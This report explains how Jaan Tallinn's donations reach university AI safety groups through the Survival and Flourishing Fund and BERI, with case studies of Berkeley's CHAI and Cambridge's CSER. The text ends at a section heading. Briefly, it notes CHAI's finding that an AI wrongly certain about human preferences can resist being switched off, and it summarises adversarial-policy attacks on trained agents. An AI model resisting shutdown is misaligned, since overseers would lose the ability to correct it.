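# Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and BERI as funders of university AI safety groups

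## How Tallinn's money reaches a university group

Jaan Tallinn is an Estonian programmer and investor who helped build Skype and now gives away tens of millions of dollars a year. Much of that money supports work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some of it funds research groups at universities, including Berkeley, Cambridge, Oxford and Stanford. Two organisations, both built partly with his donations, handle much of the work of getting the money to these groups. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a US public charity that buys, hires and pays on behalf of research groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) collects applications, has a changing group of evaluators judge them, and recommends how much to give each applicant.

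### The donor

Tallinn worked on Kazaa, a peer-to-peer file-sharing program, and then used similar technology as one of the first engineers at Skype. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, calls him a co-founder of Skype and repeats another business publication's estimate that his fortune was $900 million in 2019. Tallinn told Kahn that he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency and donated it in that form, because selling it first would have incurred capital gains tax and left him less to give.

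The minimum Tallinn pledged to give also depended on the price of cryptocurrency. His public commitment, *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, covered the years 2020 to 2024. In *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview*, Tallinn (2025) calculated the 2024 minimum as $42 million, which was 20,000 times that year's lowest ether price of $2,100. His donations that year funded $51 million of grants to final recipients, plus $2 million for administration and software.

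Kahn traces Tallinn's worry about AI to his early investment in DeepMind, the London company that Google later bought, but his interest in AI may well be older. At EA Global in 2018, a conference of the effective altruism movement (which tries to direct charity by evidence and calculation), the interviewer Nathan Labenz recalled first meeting Tallinn eight years earlier, around 2010, the year DeepMind was founded. Tallinn had just left Skype, was giving a talk at a Singularity Summit event, and was trying to work out what to do next. He went on to co-found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts. According to his biography at LCFI, a Cambridge centre for research on AI, he was a director of DeepMind as well as an investor.

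Tallinn's priorities start with superhuman AI but have always extended beyond it. In 2018 and 2020 he gave ether and bitcoin, worth about $750,000 at the time, to Faculty AI, a London company, for work on bias, privacy and transparency in present-day systems. He argued to Kahn that a method for explaining a medical model's output might also make it safer to deploy a system smarter than people. For the 2026 grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran one track on AI and the concentration of authority and another on AI that empowers the disempowered, and it opened separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, all with Tallinn as funder. His written priorities guide SFF's evaluators but do not bind them, so a university lab does not have to work on extinction risk to have a chance at a grant.

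### BERI, and the hand-off of 2019

Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, founded BERI in 2017. One of its first grants came that March from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within effective altruism, which paid $14,838.02 of the $50,000 Critch had requested. The fund's payout report, *March 2017* (2017), describes BERI as a non-profit that would give researchers administrative, technical and expert help. BERI would stay independent of any university so that it could serve several organisations and act faster than a university can.

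Within months BERI was also making grants. *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (Rice, 2018) dates the grants programme to September 2017, when BERI awarded $100,000 each to the Future of Life Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI. In December Tallinn donated about $5 million to the programme. A month later BERI awarded $800,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs training in reasoning, to help it buy a permanent venue. None of these recipients was a university. In its early years, BERI both provided administrative support to academics and passed money from Tallinn to other charities.

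A wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, breaks down BERI's income up to July 2022:

| Source | Amount received by July 2022 |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | over $7 million |
| Open Philanthropy | over $3.3 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | over $1.6 million |
| Future Fund | $100,000 |
| Others | about $5 million |

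Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The total is roughly $17 million. Tallinn personally gave about two-fifths of it and was also SFF's primary funder. According to the EA Forum's edit log, a user named "sawyer" entered these figures on 20 July 2022. Sawyer Bernath has run BERI since 2020, so the figures are probably BERI's own.

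In 2019, BERI gave up regranting Tallinn's money. Griffes (2019), in *[Link] BERI handing off Jaan Tallinn's grantmaking*, posted the announcement on 27 August. BERI planned for one or more separate teams to take over its role in Tallinn's grants to charities. Critch would oversee the change and would probably continue advising Tallinn independently. BERI kept making grants to individuals as part of its work with particular research groups. The passage Griffes quoted gives no reason for these arrangements. As a result of the change, BERI became mainly a service organisation, and someone else had to organise the choice of grants.

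The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI's grants programme, money that Tallinn had earlier given to BERI. SFF calls itself a "virtual fund". It runs the applications and evaluation, and donors decide where to give. Most of the money is held in a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a public charity. Once a donor has paid in, the charity owns the money, and the donor or an adviser recommends where it should go. A separate company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, builds the software and handles some other payments. Critch established SFF with Tallinn's support. He still volunteers as BERI's President and holds a part-time post at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which BERI has supported since its first year.

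### How the S-Process divides the money

SFF's procedure for dividing the money is the S-Process. The S stands for simulation. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, SFF credits the design to Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka, a programmer who leads the Berkeley non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure. The evaluators, whom SFF calls Recommenders, read the applications and meet several times to discuss them. They do not vote. Each one enters a marginal utility function for each applicant, which is an estimate of how much good the next dollar would do, given the dollars that the applicant already has. In its simplest form the function is a falling straight line:

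value of the next dollar = a × (1 − x/b)

Here x is the money already allocated to the applicant, a is the value of the first dollar, and b is the amount at which more money would do no good. The funder fills in the same kind of function for each Recommender to show how much he wants to defer to that person and how quickly that willingness declines as the person allocates more money. The software then distributes the budget in small slices. Each slice goes to the Recommender whom the funder values most at that moment, then to the applicant whom that Recommender values most.

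In a hypothetical example of this effect, a funder has $100,000 to give in slices of $10,000. Two Recommenders, Ada and Ben, have read applications from a laboratory, a summer school and a journal. The funder values the first dollar given through Ada at 10 points and the first given through Ben at 7.5. Every value, whether the funder's or a Recommender's, drops by one point with each slice until it reaches zero.

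| Applicant | Ada's value for the first dollar | Ben's value for the first dollar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10 | 5 | $40,000 |
| Summer school | 7.5 | 0 | $20,000 |
| Journal | 0 | 8 | $40,000 |

Ada directs the first three slices, because the funder's value for her (10, then 9, then 8) stays above Ben's 7.5, and she gives all three to the laboratory. The funder's value for her then falls to 7, so Ben directs the fourth slice and gives it to the journal. Ada directs the fifth. The laboratory already has $30,000 and another slice there is worth only 7 to her, so she funds the summer school, which she values at 7.5. By the end Ada has directed six slices and Ben four. Ben also thought fairly well of the laboratory, but he didn't need to fund it because Ada already had.

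The summer school and the journal both get money although one of the two Recommenders thought them worthless. One strong advocate is enough if the funder trusts that advocate. Averaging the two opinions would instead favour the applicant that both Recommenders like, and the same budget would give the laboratory $50,000, the summer school $20,000 and the journal $30,000. SFF now uses both methods. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), a Synthetic Mean Recommender, a simulated evaluator with the average of everyone's functions, takes part alongside the human Recommenders. It accounted for $3.58 million of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended in 2025.

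Actual rounds also include grants backed by only one group of Recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $326,000 for an AI governance lab at Brown University, all of it from the three Recommenders on the Fairness Track and none from the other tracks or the synthetic mean. The funder's weights can also move spending far from the planned budgets. SFF expected the three Freedom Track Recommenders of 2025 to direct between $2 million and $4 million, but they directed $13.99 million.

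The result is still advice to Tallinn, who can adjust the final amounts. SFF warns that some recommendations may never become grants because they prove too difficult or slow to arrange. Its public list therefore shows recommendations rather than confirmed payments.

### Gates and side doors

An application normally needs the backing of a Speculator before the Recommenders have to look at it. Tallinn or an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) picks the Speculators, who can approve quick grants from a personal budget. According to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, the scheme began in 2022 with about 20 Speculators, who had $4 million between them. By February 2025, it had about 40 Speculators and $20 million, according to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. A Speculation Grant guarantees the applicant a place in the next round, and over 95 per cent of the applications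 that Recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one.

SFF later subtracts the early grant from the amount recommended in the round. A lab that has already received $40,000 and is recommended for $170,000 gets another $130,000. If the recommendation is smaller than the early grant, the lab keeps the early grant and gets nothing more. In 2024, for example, a lab at the Australian National University had a Speculation Grant of $480,000 and a round recommendation of $32,000.

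Since 2025, applicants have also been able to take some or all of their money as a matching pledge, which SFF's funders pay only if the recipient raises outside donations. The rate might be $0.50, $1 or $3 for each outside dollar. Applicants who accepted this condition scored better in the simulation because the algorithm counted the outside money as part of the benefit. SFF marks these sums with a ‡ on its list, and they may not have been paid.

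The Initiative Committee takes no applications. Tallinn, Critch and Eric Rogstad, another adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), discuss ideas with two to five anonymous voters, who approve or reject each grant. The committee then approaches the recipients. The committee grants that SFF lists for 2024 total about $16.6 million, compared with $19.86 million expected from that year's S-Process round. The largest was $4 million to MILA, an AI research institute in Montreal. Tallinn sometimes also makes grants alone. In one earlier round, SFF reported a "unilateral grant" from him to MIT beyond what the S-Process had recommended.

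### From the donor's account to the group's expenses

Who will sign the employment contract or buy the computers depends on the receiving charity, the legal body that takes the money for the group. The recommendation alone doesn't settle this. Four terms from university finance help explain the arrangements.

- A **gift** is money for which the donor gets nothing in return. The donor may restrict it to a purpose, such as one professor's research, but cannot demand a particular result.
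- A **sponsored research grant** pays for a defined project under an agreement, usually with a budget, reports and terms on intellectual property.
- **Indirect costs**, also called overhead, are the share of a grant that a university takes for buildings and administration. Universities generally charge them in full on sponsored research and take much less, or nothing, from gifts.
- A **fiscal sponsor** is a charity that holds money and signs contracts for a project with no charitable status of its own.

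Most of SFF's entries for universities describe the grant as "general support" of a named lab or centre, which is gift wording, but the university decides whether to classify the money as a gift or as sponsorship. SFF's 2026 grants require recipients by default to release intellectual property under open licences, and a university office could reasonably treat that condition as a term of sponsorship. Some entries specify in advance how overhead will be handled. The MILA entry, for example, allows a portion of the grant to be spent on "related overhead costs".

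On the university route, the money moves as follows:

1. Tallinn pays into the donor-advised fund. The charity that hosts the fund now owns the money.
2. After the round, the host charity pays the university or the university's own fundraising charity. SFF's lists include Cornell University, the Regents of the University of California and the University of Oxford Development Trust Fund.
3. The university credits an account for the professor or centre and deducts any indirect costs or gift fee.
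4. The professor decides what the group needs, and a university officer signs for it. New staff are university employees. The university's pay scales, hiring procedures and purchasing rules apply to every expense.

The BERI route starts with the same recommendation and separates from the university route at the payment:

1. The host charity pays BERI. The stated purpose is usually support for a "collaboration", BERI's word for its standing arrangement with one research group. BERI-CLTC, for instance, is its arrangement with the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley.
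2. BERI keeps the money in its own accounts and sets it aside for that group.
3. The group's researchers ask for what they need, such as a contractor, a software licence or a venue for a workshop.
4. BERI checks that the expense serves its charitable purpose, then signs the contract, pays the bill or hires the person. BERI's policies and US charity law govern the spending.

On this second path, the money never enters the university's accounts, so the university can't take indirect costs from it, though BERI has its own costs to cover. But an engineer on BERI's payroll is a visitor on campus and needs the university's permission for a desk, a network account or access to restricted data. The group also depends on BERI's staff to release any unspent money, which belongs to BERI.

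A grant that lists BERI as the receiving charity did not necessarily go to a university group. SFF requires every non-profit applicant to be a charity or have a fiscal sponsor, and BERI also sponsors several projects outside universities. BERI is listed for seven entries in the 2026 Main Round. One is for BERI itself, two are for the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity and the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, and the rest include independent projects such as GreenEarth. SFF lets a university submit several applications in one round, as long as each comes from a distinct lab or project with its own plan.

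### The size of the 2026 round

SFF has grown quickly from its first $2 million. A copy of its front page on the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, lists yearly totals of $5 million for 2020, $20 million for 2021, $41 million for 2024 and $35 million for 2025. SFF expects the 2026 Main Round alone to distribute $63.64 million. It had planned for $14–28 million, with $10–20 million for the Main Track and $2–4 million for each of the two specialised tracks.

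Much of the increase comes from a second funder, Dustin Moskovitz. The 2025 announcement named only Tallinn, while well over half of the 2026 entries name both Tallinn and Moskovitz and list two amounts. If the second amount is Moskovitz's, as the order of the names implies, the 2026 entries add up to about $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz, including matching pledges. Tallinn's share would then be close to the total for the 2025 round, and Moskovitz's money would account for nearly all of the growth since then.

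Universities receive little of this money directly. Seven of the Main Round's entries list a university as the receiving charity, and they total about $1.05 million, less than 2 per cent of the round.

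## The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) used both routes more than any other university group Tallinn has funded. Between the second half of 2020 and the first half of 2023, SFF recommended almost $3 million for CHAI's work. The earlier recommendations named the university's fundraising charity as the recipient, and the later ones named BERI, which had been helping CHAI since 2017.

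Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer science professor and co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded CHAI in 2016 and became its faculty director. *Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) lists nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and five staff. CHAI is based at the Berkeley AI Research Lab and has branches at Michigan and Cornell. Most of its money came as gifts from organisations and individuals.

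CHAI's research starts from a criticism of how engineers usually build AI. They give a system a fixed objective, such as keeping users engaged with a social media feed, and the system pursues it even where the objective leaves out something people care about. Russell instead proposes a machine whose objective is to help people get the future they prefer, which starts out uncertain what they prefer and treats their behaviour as evidence. CHAI studies this mathematically as an "assistance game" between a person and a machine. One early result was that such a machine will let a person switch it off, because it assumes the person knows better. Russell acknowledges that a machine that has wrongly become certain about people's preferences can still resist being switched off.

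### Why CHAI wanted outside help

The first jobs BERI did for CHAI were small. CHAI held its first annual workshop on 5 and 6 May 2017, according to the *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. BERI hired an event coordinator because some of the work fell outside office hours and Berkeley's staff were not available at short notice. BERI also lent CHAI a web developer. Until then, Smitha Milli, a student researcher, had maintained the website she built for CHAI.

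BERI (2017) used both examples in a grant proposal to Open Philanthropy, with testimonials from Milli and from Russell's administrator. The testimonials are first-hand, but BERI chose them to support a request for money. They also describe delays more than prohibitions. For example, CHAI was already trying to hire its own web contractor through Berkeley, and BERI's developer filled in meanwhile.

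For larger jobs, the proposal's argument is about careers. In its account, young academics advance by publishing, so they gain little from cleaning up software or rebuilding someone else's algorithm, but a contractor who hopes to work in industry can show an employer the finished product. BERI offered to hire such contractors, usually trying them out for two months before giving them larger projects. It also wanted freedom to move money between roles within the CHAI budget. The roles it listed ranged from machine learning engineer to typesetter and illustrator.

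Open Philanthropy gave BERI the full $403,890 it had requested. BERI had budgeted $241,400 for CHAI's contractors over a year and a half and $162,490 for its own core operations. In explaining the grant, Open Philanthropy said it had the impression that universities often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support. It also thought BERI might later help other universities in the same way.

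### Tallinn's money by both routes

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists six recommendations for CHAI:

| Round | Funder | Purpose | Receiving charity | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, second half | Jaan Tallinn | CHAI | UC Berkeley Foundation | $779,000 |
| 2021, first half | Jaan Tallinn | Andrew Critch's work at CHAI | UC Berkeley Foundation | $898,000 |
| 2021, second half | Jaan Tallinn | BERI-CHAI collaboration | BERI | $248,000 |
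| 2021, second half | Jed McCaleb | BERI-CHAI collaboration | BERI | $250,000 |
| 2022, second half | Jaan Tallinn | BERI-CHAI collaboration | BERI | $168,000 |
| 2023, first half | Jaan Tallinn | BERI-CHAI collaboration | BERI | $631,000 |

The university received $1.677 million directly, and $1.297 million went through BERI. McCaleb, a programmer who made his fortune in cryptocurrency, supplied $250,000 of the BERI money. Just over 60 per cent of Tallinn's money went directly to the university.

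Every SFF recommendation named the UC Berkeley Foundation until the middle of 2021 and BERI after that. SFF does not explain the change in its entries, but the recommendations' different purposes may account for part of it. Critch, a co-founder of BERI, became CHAI's first research scientist in March 2018. BERI can pay an engineer to work with a Berkeley group, but only Berkeley can appoint someone to its own research staff, so there was good reason to send a gift supporting his position through the university.

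The recommendation for Critch was larger than the one for the whole centre six months earlier. He later wrote a paper with Scott Emmons, Russell and two others, which they presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2022. It concerns teams of interchangeable players who all receive the same payoff. They proved that if the players share a strategy that no small common change can improve, no single player can do better by switching alone. The result is relevant to whether several AI systems trained together will cooperate reliably.

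The effect of the $779,000 on CHAI as a whole is harder to isolate, because the centre had many donors. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) lists 54 papers published by CHAI's researchers in the 18 months from mid-2020 to the end of 2021. Six students finished their doctorates and took jobs at places including DeepMind, MIT and Stanford, and CHAI gained a postdoctoral researcher and eight graduate students. The gift helped pay for a centre that was growing and placing its students well, but some of this work was under way before SFF recommended the gift.

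### Other funders in the same account

Tallinn was not the largest funder of BERI's work for CHAI. Open Philanthropy made five grants for it, with a combined value of $2,985,050:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | $403,890 | BERI's core staff and contractors for CHAI |
| January 2019 | $250,000 | Machine learning engineers |
| November 2019 | $705,000 | One year of machine learning researchers and two years of support for CHAI |
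| February 2022 | $1,126,160 | A compute cluster, other computing and a part-time administrator |
| After February 2022 | $500,000 | Interns' stipends, software and computing over two years |

Tallinn's three recommendations through BERI total $1.047 million, less than the grant for the compute cluster. They make up about a quarter of the $4.28 million that Open Philanthropy, Tallinn and McCaleb together intended for this work. Open Philanthropy's four dated grants for CHAI in the table account for about three-quarters of everything it had given BERI by July 2022.

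Open Philanthropy also made grants to both UC Berkeley and BERI, for different purposes. Its August 2016 grant to UC Berkeley launched CHAI, and its later grants to BERI paid for the extra help and equipment the new centre needed. A separate grant of $59,400 to BERI supported the InterACT Laboratory, the research group of Anca Dragan, who also advises CHAI's students. Open Philanthropy gave BERI another $150,000 in general support to set up new collaborations beyond CHAI.

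The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, also supported the BERI-CHAI collaboration in 2023. Its *2023 Grants* gives the purpose of the grant but not the amount. The institute was a funder in SFF's second round that year, and 13 of the 16 recipients it lists also appear among SFF's recommendations for 2023. It may therefore have relied on the same evaluation that led to Tallinn's $631,000. If so, its grant is weak evidence that the institute independently judged CHAI worth funding.

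### Engineers

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $250,000 to hire machine learning research engineers for CHAI, temporarily or permanently. Open Philanthropy had talked to professors and students and concluded that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering support. The $705,000 grant in November included another year of support for machine learning researchers on BERI's payroll, according to Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give.

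Academic research groups usually lack a dedicated engineer, and doctoral students write most of the code for their own papers. The engineer BERI had described in 2017 would publish CHAI's software for others to use, rebuild published results in a form CHAI could work with, and measure which algorithms performed best. BERI could recruit for these tasks without first creating a university post, but it still needed money in advance. It told Open Philanthropy that it could not easily rely on contractors unless it could guarantee them at least a year of work.

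CHAI's reports name two research engineers. Cody Wild left for Google Research, and Steven Wang left to take a master's degree at ETH Zurich. Both did the kind of work the grants were meant to support, but Russell does not name their employer, so it is possible but not certain that BERI paid them.

Wild and five co-authors wrote *Adversarial Policies*, a 2020 paper on the weaknesses of AI systems that learn by trial and error. They took simulated players that performed well in two-player contests and trained new opponents against them. Some of the opponents won without becoming good at the game, by moving in strange ways that led the other player to make mistakes, even though that player had seemed robust in other tests. The study established a line of research, and four of its authors, though not Wild, later helped to show in another paper that the same approach could defeat a superhuman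 Go program. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, describes the winning method as a "silly strategy" that no human would fall for.

Wang was a co-author of *imitation*, a software package that CHAI researchers and others described in a November 2022 paper. In imitation learning, a machine learns a task from examples of someone doing it. The package provides clean, ready-made versions of the main algorithms, so researchers can compare them without writing their own. BERI had wanted an engineer to do very similar work five years earlier. Wild and Wang also worked together on a 2021 study that tested whether a system imitates better if it first learns a useful summary of the images it sees.

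These papers make Open Philanthropy's reasoning plausible, but they don't show how much CHAI would have produced without the engineers, since students and professors were co-authors on all of them. In its 2017 proposal, BERI planned to collect better evidence by recording requests for help, contractors' hours and researchers' satisfaction, perhaps with estimates of the time it had saved them. It intended to share these records with funders in confidence, not on its website. BERI's January 2022 survey pooled answers from 14 university collaborations, so it can't show how much difference the engineers made at CHAI.

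### The compute cluster

A compute cluster is a set of linked machines that researchers share to train and test AI models. A group can also rent the same capacity by the hour from a cloud company. Buying machines costs more at the start, but each further experiment is then cheap, as long as someone keeps them running.

In February 2022 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $1,126,160 to set up a computing cluster for CHAI's own use, buy computing resources and pay a part-time system administrator. BERI had announced an experimental programme of computing grants in its first year.

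Open Philanthropy named no specific obstacle at Berkeley, but paying through BERI kept the hardware and the administrator's post outside the university's purchasing and hiring rules. A part-time job serving one research group also suited BERI, which hired contractors and part-time staff for academics.

Even with payment going through BERI, CHAI needed Berkeley's agreement for the room, electricity and network connection if the cluster stood on campus. Open Philanthropy said that BERI would "facilitate the creation" of the cluster for CHAI's use, but this doesn't specify who would own the machines. If BERI owned them, CHAI would not automatically keep them if the collaboration ended.

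The announcement is evidence of what Open Philanthropy meant to buy, but it doesn't show how much research the cluster supported. A fair test of that would be how many hours the machines ran and what CHAI would have paid a cloud company for the same use.

### Interns

Open Philanthropy's $500,000 for interns covered two years, an average of $250,000 a year, and was specified for research stipends, software and computing. A university could easily require a separate process for each: an appointment or award for the intern, a software purchase, and access to machines. BERI could pay for all three from one account.

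The advantage is probably greatest for an intern from another university, who is not already in Berkeley's system and whose summer may be over before a slow appointment comes through. CHAI already had a way to bring in Berkeley's own undergraduates. Micah Carroll, for instance, worked with CHAI before he graduated in statistics in 2019, then stayed as a doctoral student and studied how recommendation systems can shift their users' preferences.

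CHAI treated interns as part of its training programme. According to its report for 2020, they had access to weekly seminars, specialised graduate courses, and advice from faculty and graduate students. Doctoral students selected and supervised the interns, and those who did so said the experience had improved their management skills and advanced their own research. Their accounts support the idea that internships help mentors as well as interns, but they predate the $500,000 grant and concern the mentors more than the interns. Whether the stipends brought new people into the field would depend on what the interns did next and how many would have entered it anyway.

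### CHAI's money since 2023

SFF last recommended a grant naming CHAI in the first half of 2023, for $631,000. It continued to recommend money for other BERI collaborations, including the one with the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity in both 2025 and 2026, so the lack of later recommendations naming CHAI does not reflect a general end to this kind of grant.

It is unclear whether the BERI-CHAI collaboration is still active in 2026. BERI could have kept spending earlier grants after 2023, and other donors can give to it without going through SFF. CHAI has continued, and its *Our People* page still listed Russell in September 2026.

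In his May 2023 report, the latest firm account of CHAI's income, Russell describes the centre as supported by gifts from independent donors. CHAI had held its first government-funded workshop only in October 2022, with support from the US National Science Foundation. The 51 participants worked on a research agenda for AI systems that engineers could prove safe. A workshop grant pays for one event and does not replace the gifts that support a research centre.

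Some of CHAI's people have moved to organisations that need neither route. Adam Gleave, first author on *Adversarial Policies*, finished his doctorate and went to FAR AI, a non-profit he had co-founded. FAR AI takes on safety research projects that are too large for an academic group to lead, and it can hire its own engineers. In the 2023 round that included its last recommendation for CHAI, SFF recommended two grants to FAR AI totalling $3.09 million, slightly more than its six recommendations for CHAI combined.

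## The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge

Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge with Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, and Huw Price, a professor of philosophy at Cambridge. CSER studies threats that could wipe out humanity or bring down civilisation, including engineered diseases, environmental damage and AI. Tallinn paid to set it up, and SFF recommended another $292,000 for it between 2019 and 2021. Most of that money went to the university, and BERI handled about a fifth.

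### The founding gift

Tallinn initially spent close to $200,000 on CSER, according to *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, a 2018 Popular Science profile of him. The founders had announced the centre in November 2012, before they had premises or long-term funding. The following year, CSER's acting manager wrote in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk* that the initial funding would pay for lectures, workshops, public outreach and the staff time needed to apply for larger grants. It would also buy some of the manager's time from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which could then hire part-time staff to fill the gap. A humanities research centre at Cambridge agreed to host CSER and help with logistics.

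The largest of the early applications went to the European Research Council in January 2013. Price, Rees, the economist Partha Dasgupta and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asked it to fund a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". The bid passed the first two rounds, and the acting manager hoped to hire a full research team in spring 2014 if it succeeded. According to the Centre's *About us*, the first postdoctoral researchers didn't start until September 2015, so the bid probably failed.

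Two of the achievements CSER lists date from before those researchers arrived. In January 2015 it helped organise a conference in Puerto Rico, which led to an open letter from thousands of researchers supporting work on safe and beneficial AI. It also helped organise workshops at the Vatican that, by its own account, contributed to Pope Francis's encyclical on the environment, published that June. The founders and their advisers already had the contacts for this kind of work, so CSER could do a lot with a modest budget for meetings and a manager's time. But it shared the organising with others in both cases, and it is hard to say how much either result depended on CSER.

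Tallinn told Popular Science that CSER's work on climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons was "really just gateway drugs". He hoped that people who came for these familiar risks would stay for superhuman AI. When the University of Cambridge announced the centre, it spoke of giving these issues "prominence and academic respectability". If the gift was meant mainly to build that respectability rather than to produce research, its success depends less on how many AI papers CSER published than on whether established academics began to take AI risk seriously. The Puerto Rico letter is some evidence that they did.

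### Tallinn's share of CSER's income

Tallinn probably provided most of CSER's funding in its first year. His share shrank as institutions with larger budgets began to support the centre.

One of these was the Templeton World Charity Foundation, which paid for a research project on managing extreme technological risk. According to the Centre's *CCCR 2018*, the same grant made possible a two-day conference at Jesus College, Cambridge, in April 2018. Tallinn was probably there, since the Popular Science reporter ate with him in the college's dining hall during a conference that year.

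Some of CSER's salary funding came from within Cambridge. The Isaac Newton Trust's *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018) lists a grant of £668,145 over five years towards salary costs. That was about $930,000 at the exchange rate then, more than three times the total of SFF's five recommendations.

The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn also co-founded, later paid for a director at CSER. The institute's *University of Cambridge* gives the amount as $1 million and says this support let CSER fund the post for five years. Matthew Connelly was due to start as director in July 2023. This money should not count as Tallinn's, because the institute has had other large donors, including Elon Musk, who gave it $10 million in 2015.

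Tallinn's first gift and the SFF recommendations come to about $490,000. That is about a fifth of the roughly $2.4 million total when grants from the Isaac Newton Trust and the Future of Life Institute are included. His share of CSER's whole income since 2012 may well be smaller, because this total leaves out the Templeton grant and every other donor. Any other private gifts he made outside SFF would raise his share.

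A founder's gift can also help raise more money. Tallinn's gift paid for time spent on grant applications, and in 2016 CSER launched a sister centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI), with £10 million over ten years. That is at least 50 times what Tallinn had put in at the start. He can't take all the credit, because Rees and Price were eminent Cambridge professors who might have found seed money elsewhere. The £10 million was also for LCFI's work, not CSER's running costs.

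### The recommendations of 2019 to 2021

BERI was giving away Tallinn's money between 2017 and 2019, so it would have been a natural source of grants for CSER. The *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which runs to April 2018, lists no grant from BERI to CSER. BERI could still have made one in the following 16 months, before it announced that it was handing off this grantmaking.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists five recommendations for CSER:

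| Round | Source | Receiving charity | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, third quarter | SFF's own fund | University of Cambridge | $40,000 |
| 2019, fourth quarter | SFF's own fund | Cambridge in America | $50,000 |
| 2020, first half | Jaan Tallinn | BERI | $20,000 |
| 2021, first half | Jaan Tallinn | Cambridge in America | $145,000 |
| 2021, first half | Jaan Tallinn | BERI | $37,000 |

The university route accounts for $235,000 of this and the BERI route for $57,000, or just under 20 per cent, so describing CSER simply as a group that Tallinn funded through BERI is misleading. The description is understandable, because BERI did work for the centre. Until July 2022, the EA Forum's entry on BERI listed CSER, CHAI and the Future of Humanity Institute as organisations that BERI had helped.

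The two 2019 grants, which totalled $90,000, came from SFF's own fund. SFF recommended about $1.8 million in its two 2019 rounds, less than the roughly $2 million it had received from BERI, so the $90,000 was almost certainly money that Tallinn had once given to BERI. Counting it raises the share of the $292,000 that passed through BERI to about half, but BERI had no say in how Cambridge spent the $90,000.

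Cambridge in America is the university's fundraising charity in the United States. An American donor-advised fund can give to a foreign university, but the charity that hosts the fund generally has to establish that the university is equivalent to a US public charity or supervise how it spends the money. Giving to a US charity avoids this work. BERI is also a US charity, so sending money from Tallinn's fund through either organization was easier than giving it to Cambridge directly.

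All these sums were small for SFF. CSER's $40,000 was the lowest of the six recommendations in its round. In the first half of 2021, CSER's two recommendations came to $182,000, compared with $478,000 from Tallinn for BERI's work with the Future of Humanity Institute and $1 million for David Krueger's AI research group, also at Cambridge. An evaluator could have thought well of CSER and still concluded that the next dollar would do more good elsewhere, because by 2019 the centre already had the Isaac Newton Trust's money for salaries.

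### What a small BERI account could buy

The $57,000 that SFF recommended for BERI's work with CSER would have covered only about one year of a postdoctoral researcher at Cambridge, counting pay, pension and employment taxes. It could go further on small expenses that are slow to get through a university. *BERI's 2024 goals and predictions* describes BERI's services as help with tasks that are "difficult or impossible to accomplish through existing university administration channels".

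One such task for a British group is paying someone abroad. If a CSER researcher wants to hire an editor in Chicago for three weeks' work on a report, the university may have to register the editor as a foreign supplier, check their tax status and arrange payment in dollars, all for a single invoice. BERI already holds dollars and regularly hires contractors in the United States, so it can agree terms with the editor and pay when the work is done.

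BERI could also pay for research assistance. Risto Uuk, a policy researcher, once provided research support at BERI on European AI policy, according to the Foresight Institute's *Anders Sandberg, Risto Uuk, Haydn Belfield*. His biography doesn't name the university group he was helping, but CSER might well have wanted someone like him for a few months without creating a Cambridge post.

Workshops were another likely use. CSER has held more than thirty, with guests from universities, companies and governments. University rules often require guests to buy their own flights and claim the money back, which is awkward for students or people from poorer countries. BERI can book the flights itself or pay a deposit on a venue the same day. It can also buy software subscriptions or equipment.

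BERI was much less useful for CSER's largest expense, its researchers. As at Berkeley, only the university could appoint them, and it would also have had to sponsor any foreign researcher who needed a visa for the post. The Isaac Newton Trust usually requires a department or centre to match its grants, normally with outside money, and money controlled by a charity in California might have been harder to count towards this than a gift in the university's own accounts. CSER therefore had good reasons to take most of Tallinn's money through the university and keep a small account at BERI for the rest.

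### CSER's output and how funders judged it

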